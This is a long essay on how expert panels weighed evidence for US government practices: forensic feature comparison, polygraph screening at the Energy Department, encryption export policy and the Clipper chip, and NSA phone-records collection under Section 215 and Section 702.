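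The committee's central finding was that only DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to consistently link evidence to a particular person or object. DNA analysis came out of research laboratories, and scientists can calculate how rare a given profile is in the population. A fingerprint examiner looks for corresponding ridges and decides, from training and experience, when there are enough of them. The committee complained that nobody had properly measured how often fingerprint or firearms examiners were wrong, though it did not claim that they usually were.

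The committee made 13 recommendations. The main one was for Congress to create a National Institute of Forensic Science to set standards and fund research. The committee wanted the institute outside the Justice Department because the department's main job is to investigate and prosecute crime. If the institute were part of the department, its scientists would have to criticise evidence that the department's own prosecutors relied on.

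Congress never created the institute. In 2013 the Justice Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department, instead set up the National Commission on Forensic Science, which the Justice Department hosted. NIST also began hosting committees that write technical standards for forensic laboratories. Under this arrangement, the Justice Department could order its own laboratories to follow the commission's advice, which an outside institute might not have been able to do. But the commission depended on the agency whose techniques it was judging.

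### PCAST's test of validity

In 2015 President Barack Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers from outside the government, whether more could be done to make forensic evidence reliable. It reviewed more than 2,000 papers and consulted a panel that included nine current or former federal judges. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) covers "feature-comparison" methods, in which an examiner decides whether a mark or sample from a crime scene came from the same source as one linked to a suspect.

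The council said a method had "foundational validity" if studies had shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate. The same examiner should reach the same answer twice, different examiners should agree, and researchers should know how often the answers are wrong under conditions like those of real cases. A separate test, "validity as applied", concerns whether the examiner in a particular case was capable of using the method and used it properly. The report said neither experience nor professional practices could substitute for foundational validity.

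Fingerprint and firearms comparison depend on an examiner's judgement, so nobody can test them by checking each step. The council therefore asked for "black-box" studies. In these, researchers who know the true source of each sample give pairs of samples to many examiners and count the mistakes, without considering how the examiners reach their answers. The council wanted more than one such study, by separate groups, before it would call a method valid.

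Two studies of fingerprints and only one of firearms were suitable. The table shows how often examiners in each study declared a match between samples from different sources, excluding comparisons they called inconclusive.

| Study | False matches observed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI, 2011 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade police, 2014 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Firearms, Ames Laboratory, 2014 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

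The upper bound is the highest error rate reasonably compatible with the results, at 95 per cent confidence. The council wanted jurors to hear it because a small study can produce a low rate by luck. An examiner who makes no mistakes in 100 comparisons could still have a true error rate of about 3 per cent. The Miami figure may be too high, since most of the false matches looked like clerical errors. Without those apparent clerical errors, the upper bound falls to 1 in 73.

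The council concluded that fingerprint comparison was valid, but with more false matches than many jurors would expect. Firearms comparison did not meet the council's standard for validity because only one suitable study had tested it. Bitemark analysis did much worse. The Federalist Society's *White House Science Squad Blasts Forensics* quotes the council's finding that examiners "cannot even consistently agree" on whether an injury is a human bite.

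The chance that an accused person is innocent differs from all of these rates because it also depends on how the police found the suspect. A search through millions of stored fingerprints offers many more opportunities for a chance resemblance than a comparison with one person a witness has already named.

### The Justice Department's replies

On the day of publication, the Justice Department said PCAST had left out "numerous published research studies" that seemed to meet its criteria, and that the omission discredited the report. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the department would not adopt the recommendations on which evidence courts should admit. PCAST answered in a January 2017 addendum. It had invited the department and others to name the missing studies, and in late December the department had replied that it had none to add.

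The FBI was willing to measure error rates. It had produced the fingerprint study with the lowest error rate, and the council called it a leader in such research. It also supported a second large firearms study, in which false matches came to less than 1 per cent. The department objected mainly to what the council wanted courts to do.

Several judges cited the council when they limited what firearms examiners could tell juries, as the Justice Department noted in a press release. In January 2021, a week before President Trump's first term ended, the department published an unsigned statement rejecting much of the council's reasoning on three main grounds.

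The first objection was about classification. The council had treated feature comparison as part of metrology, the science of measurement, and the department replied that examiners compare patterns visually and do not measure them. This distinction seems unimportant, because an examiner who tells a jury that a bullet came from the defendant's gun is either right or wrong, and researchers can count the errors whatever the discipline is called.

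The department also objected that the council accepted only one kind of study. This objection is stronger, because firearms examiners had made very few errors in older studies. But many of those studies used a closed set, in which every test bullet came from one of the guns supplied. An examiner could match the easy bullets first and work out the rest by elimination, which is impossible in most real cases.

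The department's best argument was that an error rate from a study does not carry over to a particular case. The average for a group of volunteers may not describe the examiner in court, some comparisons are much harder than others, and a second examiner often checks the result. The error rate itself is also open to dispute, because it depends on how inconclusive answers are counted. In the Ames study, examiners answered "inconclusive" for about a third of the pairs that came from different guns. The council excluded these answers and calculated an error rate of 1 in 66. The rate would be about 1 in 100 if they were counted as correct and about 1 in 3 if they were counted as mistakes.

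The department was right that no single number describes firearms examination, but that is a reason to measure more and doesn't show that experience is a better guide. Laboratories can put test samples into ordinary casework without telling the examiners, as Houston's public forensic laboratory has done since 2015. This would produce an error rate for the laboratory whose evidence the jury is hearing. The department's objection also applies to experience, since a long career is little evidence that an examiner is right about one difficult bullet if nobody has counted the examiner's past mistakes.

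Groups that campaign on wrongful convictions and on science in government protested against the statement. The Innocence Project's *January 13, 2021 DOJ Statement on PCAST report* (2021) criticised it within weeks. Democracy Forward's *Request for Correction Under the Information Quality Act* (2021), submitted on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked the department to retract it.

### The end of the commission, and the courts since

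The National Commission on Forensic Science had ended nearly four years before the 2021 statement. The Attorney General could end it by letting its two-year charter expire, and Jeff Sessions announced in April 2017 that he would do so. He moved the work inside the Justice Department, put a former Missouri prosecutor in charge of it, and suspended a planned review of past FBI testimony in other forensic disciplines.

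The commission had made some difference. In 2016 Lynch accepted its advice that the department's examiners should stop claiming "reasonable scientific certainty", a phrase lawyers like but which has no agreed scientific meaning. After the commission closed, the department issued rules forbidding its examiners to call their methods infallible or claim a zero error rate. The department was more willing to change how examiners described their conclusions than to let outsiders influence whether juries heard those conclusions.

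Judges can limit forensic testimony without the department's agreement. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal judges have had to decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury, and one factor they consider is a method's known or potential error rate. Many states follow a similar approach. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court ruled 4–3 that a firearms examiner should not have told a jury, without qualification, that bullets came from the defendant's revolver. The examiner could have said only that the marks were consistent with that gun.

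The federal judiciary's committee on evidence rules also took up forensic testimony after the council's report. Its amendment to Rule 702, which governs expert witnesses, took effect in December 2023. The side that calls an expert must now show that the testimony is more likely than not to meet the rule's requirements, and the expert's opinion must reflect a reliable application of the method. According to an official note, judges should receive an estimate of the error rate where possible, and forensic experts using subjective methods should avoid claiming absolute certainty.

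These changes are modest. The amended rule sets no maximum error rate and bans no method, and most courts still admit fingerprint and firearms testimony, sometimes with limits on its wording. *How trial judges should think about forensic science evidence* warns judges that most of the forensic methods American courts have admitted lack reliable data on accuracy. Because most defendants plead guilty, much of the evidence that police laboratories produce is never examined by a judge.

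### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating during questioning. The examiner compares the reactions to infer whether the person is lying. The Energy Department, which owns the American nuclear weapons laboratories, had long used polygraphs to investigate particular incidents. It began screening staff with them in 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets. Congress then expanded the programme, against the wishes of many laboratory scientists, until it could have covered more than 20,000 people.

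In November 2000 the department hired the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence. Stephen Fienberg, a statistician who later advised PCAST, chaired the committee that wrote the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The committee found 57 studies good enough to use. All of them tested people about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, and the committee concluded that such tests could distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection".

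The committee thought the polygraph was almost certainly less accurate for screening than for investigating specific incidents, because screening questions are less specific. An investigator can ask a suspect whether he took a particular file home yesterday, but a screening examiner has to ask something like whether an employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, and an honest employee may not be sure of the answer.

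Screening employees for spies is even harder because spies are rare. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than the evidence justified, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The results then depend on the threshold, which is how strong a reaction must be before the examiner fails someone. A lenient threshold fails people for fairly mild reactions, while a strict one requires strong reactions.

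| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail (true positives) | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail (false positives) | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The last row is the number of spies who fail divided by the total number of people who fail. That is 8 out of 1,606, or about 1 in 200, at the lenient threshold, and 2 out of 41, or about 1 in 20, at the strict one. The lenient test catches 80 per cent of spies and wrongly fails only 16 per cent of loyal employees, but because there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, far more loyal employees than spies fail.

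The same test would look much better in a criminal investigation where half of 100 suspects were guilty. Forty guilty people and 8 innocent ones would fail, so five out of six people who failed would be guilty. An examiner who had learned to trust the polygraph in such cases could easily overestimate it as a screening tool.

Overall accuracy is just as misleading. The strict test classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9 per cent correctly. The committee concluded that screening gave the department "an unacceptable choice" between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats.

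The committee accepted that polygraphs could be useful in other ways, since fear of the test might deter spies or prompt people to confess. But these benefits depend on people believing that the test works, whether or not it does. An agency therefore has a reason not to admit publicly that the polygraph is inaccurate, because doing so could make it less useful. The committee also warned that officials who trusted the test too much might relax other security measures.

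### How the Energy Department changed its policy

Congress had ordered the Department of Energy to take the committee's findings into account when it wrote new rules. In April 2003, the department initially proposed keeping the programme as it was. Its *Office of Counterintelligence; Polygraph Examination Regulations* (2003) argues that the committee had weighed costs against benefits and that the committee's conclusion rested partly on value judgements. The department had a different mission, and Congress had told it to minimise the risk of leaks. It also did not want to appear to be relaxing its controls while the country was at war in Iraq.

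The department was partly right, because how many loyal employees the government should investigate to find one spy is a value judgement that no table can settle. But how many spies the test would miss is a factual question, and an agency that cares above all about leaks has the most reason to worry about it.

Most of the public comments were critical, and managers at the weapons laboratories worried about morale and recruitment. Senators Pete Domenici and Jeff Bingaman, the senior Republican and Democrat on the energy committee, also objected. Both represented New Mexico, home to two of the three weapons laboratories. At a Senate hearing in September 2003, Kyle McSlarrow, the deputy energy secretary, said he had recommended cutting mandatory screening to about 4,500 people. Domenici, who had been "appalled" by the scale of testing, commended the change, according to the Congressional Research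 Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

The formal proposal, the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations*, followed in January 2005. It called the committee's concerns about false positives "compelling" but still defended some screening, citing other agencies' experience, including employees who had admitted during polygraph examinations to passing secrets to foreign intelligence services. McSlarrow had seen classified summaries of how those agencies used the polygraph. The committee had received no classified research on how people might beat the test and could not confirm that any existed. Admissions show that examinations can produce useful information, but nobody can calculate the test's accuracy from them without knowing how many spies passed.

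The department also compared a failed polygraph to an anonymous tip, which investigators check even though they know many tips are false. Likewise, a failed test would only trigger further investigation and could not be the sole reason for denying someone access to secrets. The committee had recommended this policy if screening continued at all.

The committee's own figures give this argument some support. Before the test, each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. After a failed test, the chance rises to about 1 in 200 at the lenient threshold or 1 in 20 at the strict one. Investigating the 41 people who fail at the strict threshold to find two spies might well be worthwhile. The weakness is that most spies pass at that threshold, and programmes like the department's resembled it because they failed only a small percentage of people. The department replied that every security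 check misses people. That is true, but a passed polygraph, unlike a background check, leaves officials believing that a machine has detected no lies.

In September 2006 the department went further and ended general screening without specific cause. The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) requires a test in five situations:

- a security review of the person raises concerns about foreign contacts
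- the person is to work on another agency's activities that require a test
- another agency asks for a test before the person joins it on assignment
- the person comes up in a random selection
- the department is investigating a specific incident

The department expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006 and 2007. It refused to abandon the polygraph altogether, arguing that Congress had ordered a polygraph programme and officials could not lawfully go without one. It justified random tests by citing the committee's own remark that unpredictable testing probably deters people better than testing at fixed intervals.

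The finding had more effect on the Energy Department than critics of forensic science had on the Justice Department, probably for reasons other than the quality of the research. Congress had told the Energy Department to consider the advice, and two senators on its oversight committee kept asking whether it had. The people tested were also weapons scientists whom the department could not easily replace, so they had much more influence over it than criminal defendants have over the agencies that test the evidence against them.

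The Energy Department's rule is still much the same. As of August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a security review at least every five years for employees with access to certain secrets, and lets the department demand a polygraph if the review raises concerns about foreign contacts. The rule also still includes random tests.

Other parts of the government kept using polygraphs for screening despite the committee's criticism. The CIA, the National Security Agency and the FBI polygraph their applicants, and since 2010 the law has required Customs and Border Protection to test applicants for its law enforcement jobs. In 2025 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security also used polygraphs on their own staff to look for people who had leaked to the press. The evidence for the polygraph is stronger when it is used to investigate a specific incident, such as a leak, but innocent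 people who fail can still outnumber the guilty when there are many suspects. If one of 50 officials leaked a document and all 50 took a test as accurate as the committee's lenient example, about eight innocent people would fail, and the leaker would have a one in five chance of passing.

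## Access to secret evidence: encryption and phone records

Kyle McSlarrow, the deputy energy secretary, defended polygraph screening partly on the basis of classified summaries. An agency that relies on secret evidence can answer any critic by saying that the critic would agree if they knew what the agency knows. Outsiders cannot test this claim, so they cannot rebut it even when the agency is wrong.

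The preface to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study of encryption policy, calls officials' claim that secret evidence supports their policy "essentially a plea for trust". It also quotes the best argument for granting that trust, made in 1982 by Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the CIA. Inman argued that the reasons for protecting information are often more sensitive than the information itself, so officials cannot explain them in public without doing the damage they want to prevent. Disclosure has caused such damage, as when Libya changed its codes after press reports that the United States had deciphered Libyan messages about a bombing in West Berlin.

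Governments sometimes give a few outsiders security clearances so that they can read the secret evidence and tell everyone else whether it supports the agency's claim. The US government tried this in the 1990s with encryption and after 2013 with the collection of phone records.

### The Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 56-bit key therefore takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit key.

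In the early 1990s Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but the government classed it as a munition for export. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on which products could leave the country. Under a deal made in 1992, companies could easily export products with keys of up to 40 bits. Diffie and Landau (2000) estimate in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that a personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to build two versions of each product, so the export rules also weakened the encryption sold at home.

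In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones that the NSA had designed. Each chip had an 80-bit key, and two government agencies would each keep half of a copy of it. Under this arrangement, known as key escrow, police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to the call. The government adopted the chip for its own sensitive calls and hoped that industry would follow, but companies strongly objected to the government holding the keys, and few bought it.

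The Clipper chip's encryption method, Skipjack, was classified. To reassure the public, the government let five outside cryptographers examine it. In July 1993 they reported no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack by trying every key in the next 30 to 40 years, or that it could be broken by a shortcut. The government declassified the method in 1998, and academic cryptographers did not find a practical way to break it, so the five reviewers seem to have been right.

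But their report covered only the encryption method. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that users could keep the chip's strong encryption and defeat the escrow. Each call carried a block of data that police needed to look up the key, and the receiving chip used a code of only 16 bits to check that the block was genuine. By guessing, a computer needed less than an hour on average to produce a false block that passed the check. The reviewers' clearances had not helped the public learn about this flaw, because their report did not assess that part of the system.

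### The cryptography committee of 1996

In November 1993, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to commission a much broader study from the National Research Council and to direct the NSA to cooperate fully. Kenneth Dam, a law professor who had held a senior post in President Reagan's State Department, chaired the committee of 16. Its members included Ann Caracristi, a former deputy director of the NSA, and Martin Hellman, who had argued publicly with the NSA in the 1970s. Hellman had helped to invent public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key.

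Thirteen of the 16 members received security clearances, the last about five months after the first meeting, and then heard a series of classified briefings. They saw themselves as standing in for well-meaning people who feared that the government was using secrecy to hide bad policies, and they tried to ask the questions those people would have asked.

The committee admitted that it could not tell whether an agency had withheld information or the information did not exist. It gave two reasons for thinking it had seen enough. Several members had worked with the agencies on classified matters and heard nothing in the briefings that contradicted their experience. The agencies also had every incentive to make the best case they could. That incentive would lead an agency to show cleared advisers any secret that helped its case, but not secrets that hurt it. The committee could still reject the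 claim that it would have agreed with the agencies if it had known more, because that claim assumes the agencies held back secrets that helped their case.

The cleared members concluded that the country could debate encryption policy without classified material. Secret details mattered to officials making immediate decisions about a particular country. For example, the briefings covered the intelligence activities of named friendly and unfriendly nations. Those officials had to know which nations were which, but people setting general policy only had to know that the United States would always have both friends and enemies. The committee published no classified annex and held back no recommendation on security grounds, and the three members without clearances signed the same report as the others.

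The National Research Council committee found that "on balance, the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages". It thought the spread of encryption was inevitable, since export controls could slow product sales but not contain knowledge. It objected mostly to the timing of key escrow. Nobody had run such a system on a large scale, criminals could easily avoid it, and nobody knew whether customers would want it, so the committee thought the government should try it on its own communications before promoting it to others.

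| The committee's advice in 1996 | Government policy by 2000 |
|---|---|
| Do not ban the manufacture, sale or use of any encryption within the United States | Imposed no ban, although the FBI's director asked in 1997 for a law requiring police access |
| Make products with 56-bit keys easy to export | Allowed this from the end of 1996 for companies that promised to develop key recovery, a form of escrow, and dropped that condition in 1998 |
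| Let approved foreign companies buy stronger products if they agree to decrypt data on lawful request | Allowed most exports of any strength after a technical review, without such an agreement |
| Explore key escrow within government before promoting it | Promoted escrow and key recovery to industry until 1998 |
| Relax export controls but do not abolish them | Kept reviews, and licences for many sales to foreign governments |

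The committee's caution also led it to judge, mistakenly, that 56-bit encryption would probably be good enough for most purposes for another decade. By early 1999 a group led by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, had broken a 56-bit key in less than a day, using nearly 100,000 networked computers and a purpose-built machine that had cost less than $250,000. Despite its secret briefings, the committee had underestimated how quickly people outside government could break this encryption.

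### Why the government gave way on encryption

Diffie and Landau write that the report had no discernible immediate effect on policy. Whitfield Diffie had invented public-key cryptography with Hellman, and he and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that wanted looser export rules. The official record still largely supports their claim. In October 1996, five months after the committee reported, Vice President Al Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. The government had adopted the committee's 56-bit figure but tied it to key recovery, which the committee had advised against promoting.

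In September 1997 Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, told senators that manufacturers should have to build key recovery into products sold in the United States. The House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies and can see far more secret material than most members of the House, then approved a similar amendment. The 1996 expert committee had also seen secret material but had advised against any such law, so access to classified evidence did not produce agreement.

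Business opposition grew quickly. In March 1998, more than 100 companies and organisations, from Microsoft to the National Rifle Association, formed a coalition against the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes a 1999 survey that found more than 800 encryption products made in 35 foreign countries, at least 167 of them strong. These findings made it hard to argue that American controls kept strong encryption out of foreign hands, although officials replied that few people used the foreign products.

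Congress then came close to loosening the controls. By 1999, a bill to do so had 257 sponsors in the House of Representatives, well over half of the 435 members but fewer than the 290 needed to override a veto if everyone voted. Five committees approved versions of the bill, but the armed services and intelligence committees rewrote theirs to strengthen the President's power over exports.

The government was also losing in court. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that requiring a licence to publish the code online violated his right to free speech. A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999. It later withdrew that decision so a larger panel could rehear the case, but there was still a real risk that the Supreme Court would strike down part of the licensing system.

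On 16 September 1999 Gore, who was running for President and wanted support from Silicon Valley, announced that export rules for encryption would mostly stop depending on key length. The new rules took effect in January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes the controls that remained: a review before sale, reporting after export, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces. By changing the rules itself, the administration avoided a law that would have taken the decision away from it.

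Legislation, litigation and foreign competition explain the change better than the committee's report does. When these pressures came together, the government gave up escrow and went further than the committee had asked. Diffie and Landau add that the armed forces wanted to buy cheaper commercial software, which would have good encryption only if companies could sell it widely.

The report probably mattered more to the argument in Congress. The administration's critics had expected a panel with so many former officials to side with it, and *Confronting a Crisis*, a comment in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, called the outcome surprising. The Congressional Research Service's briefing for members repeated the committee's finding that Congress could debate encryption without secret evidence. A member who opposed the NSA could therefore cite experts with security clearances, including one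 of the agency's former leaders. No record shows how many votes this changed.

### The claim of 54 disrupted plots

In June 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, showing that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records covered who called whom, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. The government relied on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. It argued that nearly all phone records were relevant because analysts needed the whole collection to find the useful ones.

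An analyst started with a "seed", usually a phone number with a suspected link to terrorism. The NSA could retrieve every number that had been in contact with the seed, then every number in contact with those, and then repeat the step once more. If each person had been in touch with 100 others, the third step could reach as many as a million people.

Officials defended the programme by saying that NSA surveillance had helped to disrupt 54 terrorist plots. That figure also included cases from a separate programme, under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which collects the contents of foreigners' communications. In October 2013, General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, agreed under questioning by the Senate Judiciary Committee that only 13 of the 54 cases had any connection to the United States and that phone records had been critical in perhaps one or two.

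President Barack Obama had already set up a Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies through a memorandum in August 2013. Its five members were Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser; Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA; and three law professors, Geoffrey Stone, Cass Sunstein and Peter Swire. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, exempted the group from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so it could meet in private.

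The group asked the NSA for the cases behind its claims and checked what the phone records had contributed to each. In *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), it concluded that the records had not been essential to preventing attacks and that investigators could readily have obtained the useful ones in time with ordinary court orders. It knew of no case in which the NSA could say with confidence that the outcome would have been different without the programme. The group recommended that phone companies or another private body hold the records and that the government be required to get a court order to search them.

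Morell agreed to this recommendation but thought the programme still had value. He argued in a newspaper article that it might have prevented the attacks of 11 September 2001 if it had existed then, and that it needed to succeed only once to be worth having.

### The oversight board's report on phone records

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which has more independence than a presidential review group, investigated separately. The board is an executive branch agency with a full-time chairman and four part-time members, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, according to beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report*. No more than three may belong to the same party. The law gives the board access to the agencies' classified records, and it can start an inquiry on its own initiative.

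This independence was fairly new. Congress created the original board in 2004 as part of the White House, and officials there made more than 200 changes to its first report. Lanny Davis, the board's only Democrat, resigned in protest in 2007. Congress then moved the board out of the Executive Office of the President.

PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* came out on 23 January 2014, five weeks after the Review Group's report. The board examined the cases that officials cited as successes, asking whether phone records had revealed unknown suspects or only confirmed what the FBI already knew. It found no instance in which the programme had directly contributed to discovering an unknown plot or disrupting an attack. The records had often duplicated the FBI's own work.

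In one case the programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent several thousand dollars to al-Shabaab, a militant group in Somalia. He had not been planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him without the programme.

Three of the five members also concluded that the programme was illegal. Section 215 required records to be relevant to an investigation, and they did not think records of almost every call in the country could meet that requirement. It also allowed only the FBI to collect the records, but the NSA was receiving them. As PCLOB recalled in a later report, another law forbids phone companies to share customer records with the government except in listed circumstances, and a Section 215 order is not one of them. The majority recommended ending the programme.

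Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, both Republicans and former Justice Department lawyers, dissented. Brand thought the board should leave the legal question to the courts, which were already considering it. She also argued that a tool might help stop a future attack even if it had not yet stopped one. Cook thought the majority's test was too narrow, because the records could also help investigators set priorities or rule out a connection between a foreign plot and anyone in the United States. Both supported most of the board's other recommendations, including tighter limits on searches.

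The dissents have some force, because a programme that has never stopped an attack may still be worth keeping, and its value in ruling out suspicions would not appear in a count of foiled plots. But agencies had told the public that the programme had already stopped attacks, and neither dissenter gave an example. Once advisers with security clearances had checked the cases, the dispute moved from what the programme had achieved to how much privacy a possible future benefit was worth.

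### The courts and the USA FREEDOM Act

Judges outside the secret surveillance court also disagreed about the phone records programme. On 16 December 2013 Richard Leon, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that it was probably unconstitutional. He noted that the government had not cited any case in which analysing the records had stopped an imminent attack. Eleven days later William Pauley, a federal judge in New York, upheld the programme and repeated some of the government's success stories.

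Obama announced on 17 January 2014 that he would end the programme in its existing form. He immediately reduced the searches from three steps to two and said that the surveillance court would have to approve the seed numbers. The Review Group's report was public by then, and PCLOB had briefed him on its conclusions before publishing them. Obama did not accept the board's view that the programme was illegal. The board's chairman, David Medine, told the House Judiciary Committee on 4 February that the programme should end, and the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the board's report on 12 February.

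A bill to end bulk collection failed in the Senate in November 2014. On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York overturned Pauley's decision and held that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, for reasons similar to those of the board's majority. Section 215 expired on 1 June, and the next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with phone companies and required the government to request those connected to a specific search term. Bulk collection under Section 215 ended in November 2015.

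Congress had therefore adopted the core of both groups' advice within 18 months. Snowden and the expiry date also played a part. Without Snowden, the programme would probably have continued in secret, and the expiry date meant that the programme's defenders in Congress could not simply wait. The advisers contributed evidence that legislators and judges could not easily have got elsewhere. Two groups with access to the files had looked for the phone records' contribution and found very little, so supporters could no longer rely on the claim of 54 disrupted plots.

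A federal appeals court with access to the secret record later agreed. In 2020 it ruled on Moalin's appeal, holding that the collection of his phone records had been illegal but upholding his conviction because the records had not tainted the evidence at his trial. The judges added that if officials' public statements had given the impression that the programme was important to his case, the classified record did not support that impression.

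### A favourable report on Section 702

In July 2014 the same five board members reported on Section 702, and this time they largely supported the agencies. Under Section 702 the NSA collects the emails, calls and other communications of selected foreigners abroad, with help from American companies and without individual warrants. The programme had about 89,000 targets in 2013. The board found that the programme had been valuable and that its core was lawful. In about 30 of the cases the members reviewed, the programme had provided the initial lead to previously unknown terrorists or plots.

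The difference between the two reports is good evidence that the board judged each programme on its record. The board's members had similar access and asked similar questions in both inquiries. The phone records programme had produced almost nothing of its own, while Section 702 had produced leads the board could trace. The agencies also agreed to declassify more than 100 facts for the second report, which gave outsiders more to check.

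Privacy groups were disappointed. They pointed out that the NSA also collects the messages of Americans who communicate with foreign targets, and that the FBI could search for them without a warrant. Medine and Patricia Wald, a retired judge on the board, wanted a court to approve such searches, but the other members did not. In 2023, a later board voted three to two to recommend court approval. Congress renewed the programme in April 2024 without adopting that advice, after an amendment to require warrants failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

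### The dismissals of 2025

In January 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members. One had only a few days of her term left. The other two, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The dismissals left only Beth Williams, a Republican, on a board that needs three members to conduct formal business.

The law does not explicitly require the President to have a reason for dismissing a member, so the government argued that he could dismiss members at will, as he can most executive branch officials. Reggie Walton, a federal judge in Washington, ruled for LeBlanc and Felten in May 2025, finding that Congress could not have meant the President to control a board whose job was to check the executive. The appeals court suspended his order while it considered the case.

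The case was still before the appeals court in November 2026. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, reports that the members' lawyer argued that Congress showed it wanted the board to be independent by deleting a crucial clause from the board's statute when it took the board out of the Executive Office of the President. James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, argues for the members and warns that the case could affect how other agencies operate.

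The board's staff have continued to work, and published a new report on Section 702 in April 2026, the month in which Congress had to renew it or let it lapse. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a commentary that favours renewal, says the staff found that the FBI had cut its searches for Americans' information from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and that 98.5 per cent of searches followed the rules. The staff thought new restrictions had deterred unnecessary searches but worried that agents might also be avoiding proper ones.

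The staff report's findings may well be right, but they lack a check that existed in 2014 and 2023, when members of both parties saw the files and could publish their disagreements. Some of the report also relies on the agencies' assurances. For example, Congress had widened the range of companies that must help with surveillance, and critics feared the change would reach small businesses. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the staff reported the Justice Department's assurance that it was applying the new definition only to the kind of service Congress had in mind.

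### How clearance affects advisers

Advisers with clearances may come to share the outlook of the agency they examine. They spend months with capable officials who take threats seriously, and they often hear only the agency's side. Governments also tend to choose people who have held clearances before, because they are quicker to approve and know how the agencies work. Many advisers therefore already have friends and habits from security work.

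Geoffrey Stone, a member of the Review Group, had long been involved with the American Civil Liberties Union and expected to find the NSA out of control. He later wrote that the NSA's integrity and respect for the law had surprised him. But he also said that the public should never simply trust it, and he signed a report that rejected the agency's main claim about phone records. Outsiders who cannot see the evidence cannot easily tell whether his change of mind was a sign of capture or whether he had learned something true.

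In his memoir *Secrets* (2002), Daniel Ellsberg, the defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, recalled warning Henry Kissinger in 1968 that people with access to secret intelligence soon stop listening to anyone without it, because they keep wondering what that person would say if they had seen the same intelligence. Advisers who think this way have accepted the agency's claim that outsiders' opinions count for less. The 1996 committee had some protection against this, because three of its members had no clearance and it took evidence in public from critics of the government.

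The cryptographers' committee, the Review Group and PCLOB's majority had access to secret evidence and still did not defend the policies they were examining. But these are the best-known cases, and a panel that quietly endorsed an agency would have attracted less attention. The judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance in secret, had greater access than most advisers. More than a dozen of them approved the phone records programme from 2006 onwards after hearing only from the government. The court did not write an opinion fully explaining the programme's legal basis until August 2013, after the leak.

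Both the Review Group and PCLOB recommended that someone argue the other side before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, and the USA FREEDOM Act created a panel of outsiders with security clearances whom judges can call on. Its members appear to have had some effect. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that one of them warned the court that vetting travellers with Section 702 data risked exposing Americans' identities, and there are now limits on what the NSA may pass on. According to the same commentary, those limits may be excessive.

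Clearance also restricts how advisers can use what they learn. They cannot publish a secret that proves their point unless the government declassifies it, and if an official misrepresents their findings, they may be unable to correct the record in detail. The cryptography committee offered to answer classified criticism in private, which would have helped only people who were also cleared. The executive branch decides who receives or loses a clearance, and it revoked the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's in 1954 after he had given unwelcome advice on the hydrogen bomb.

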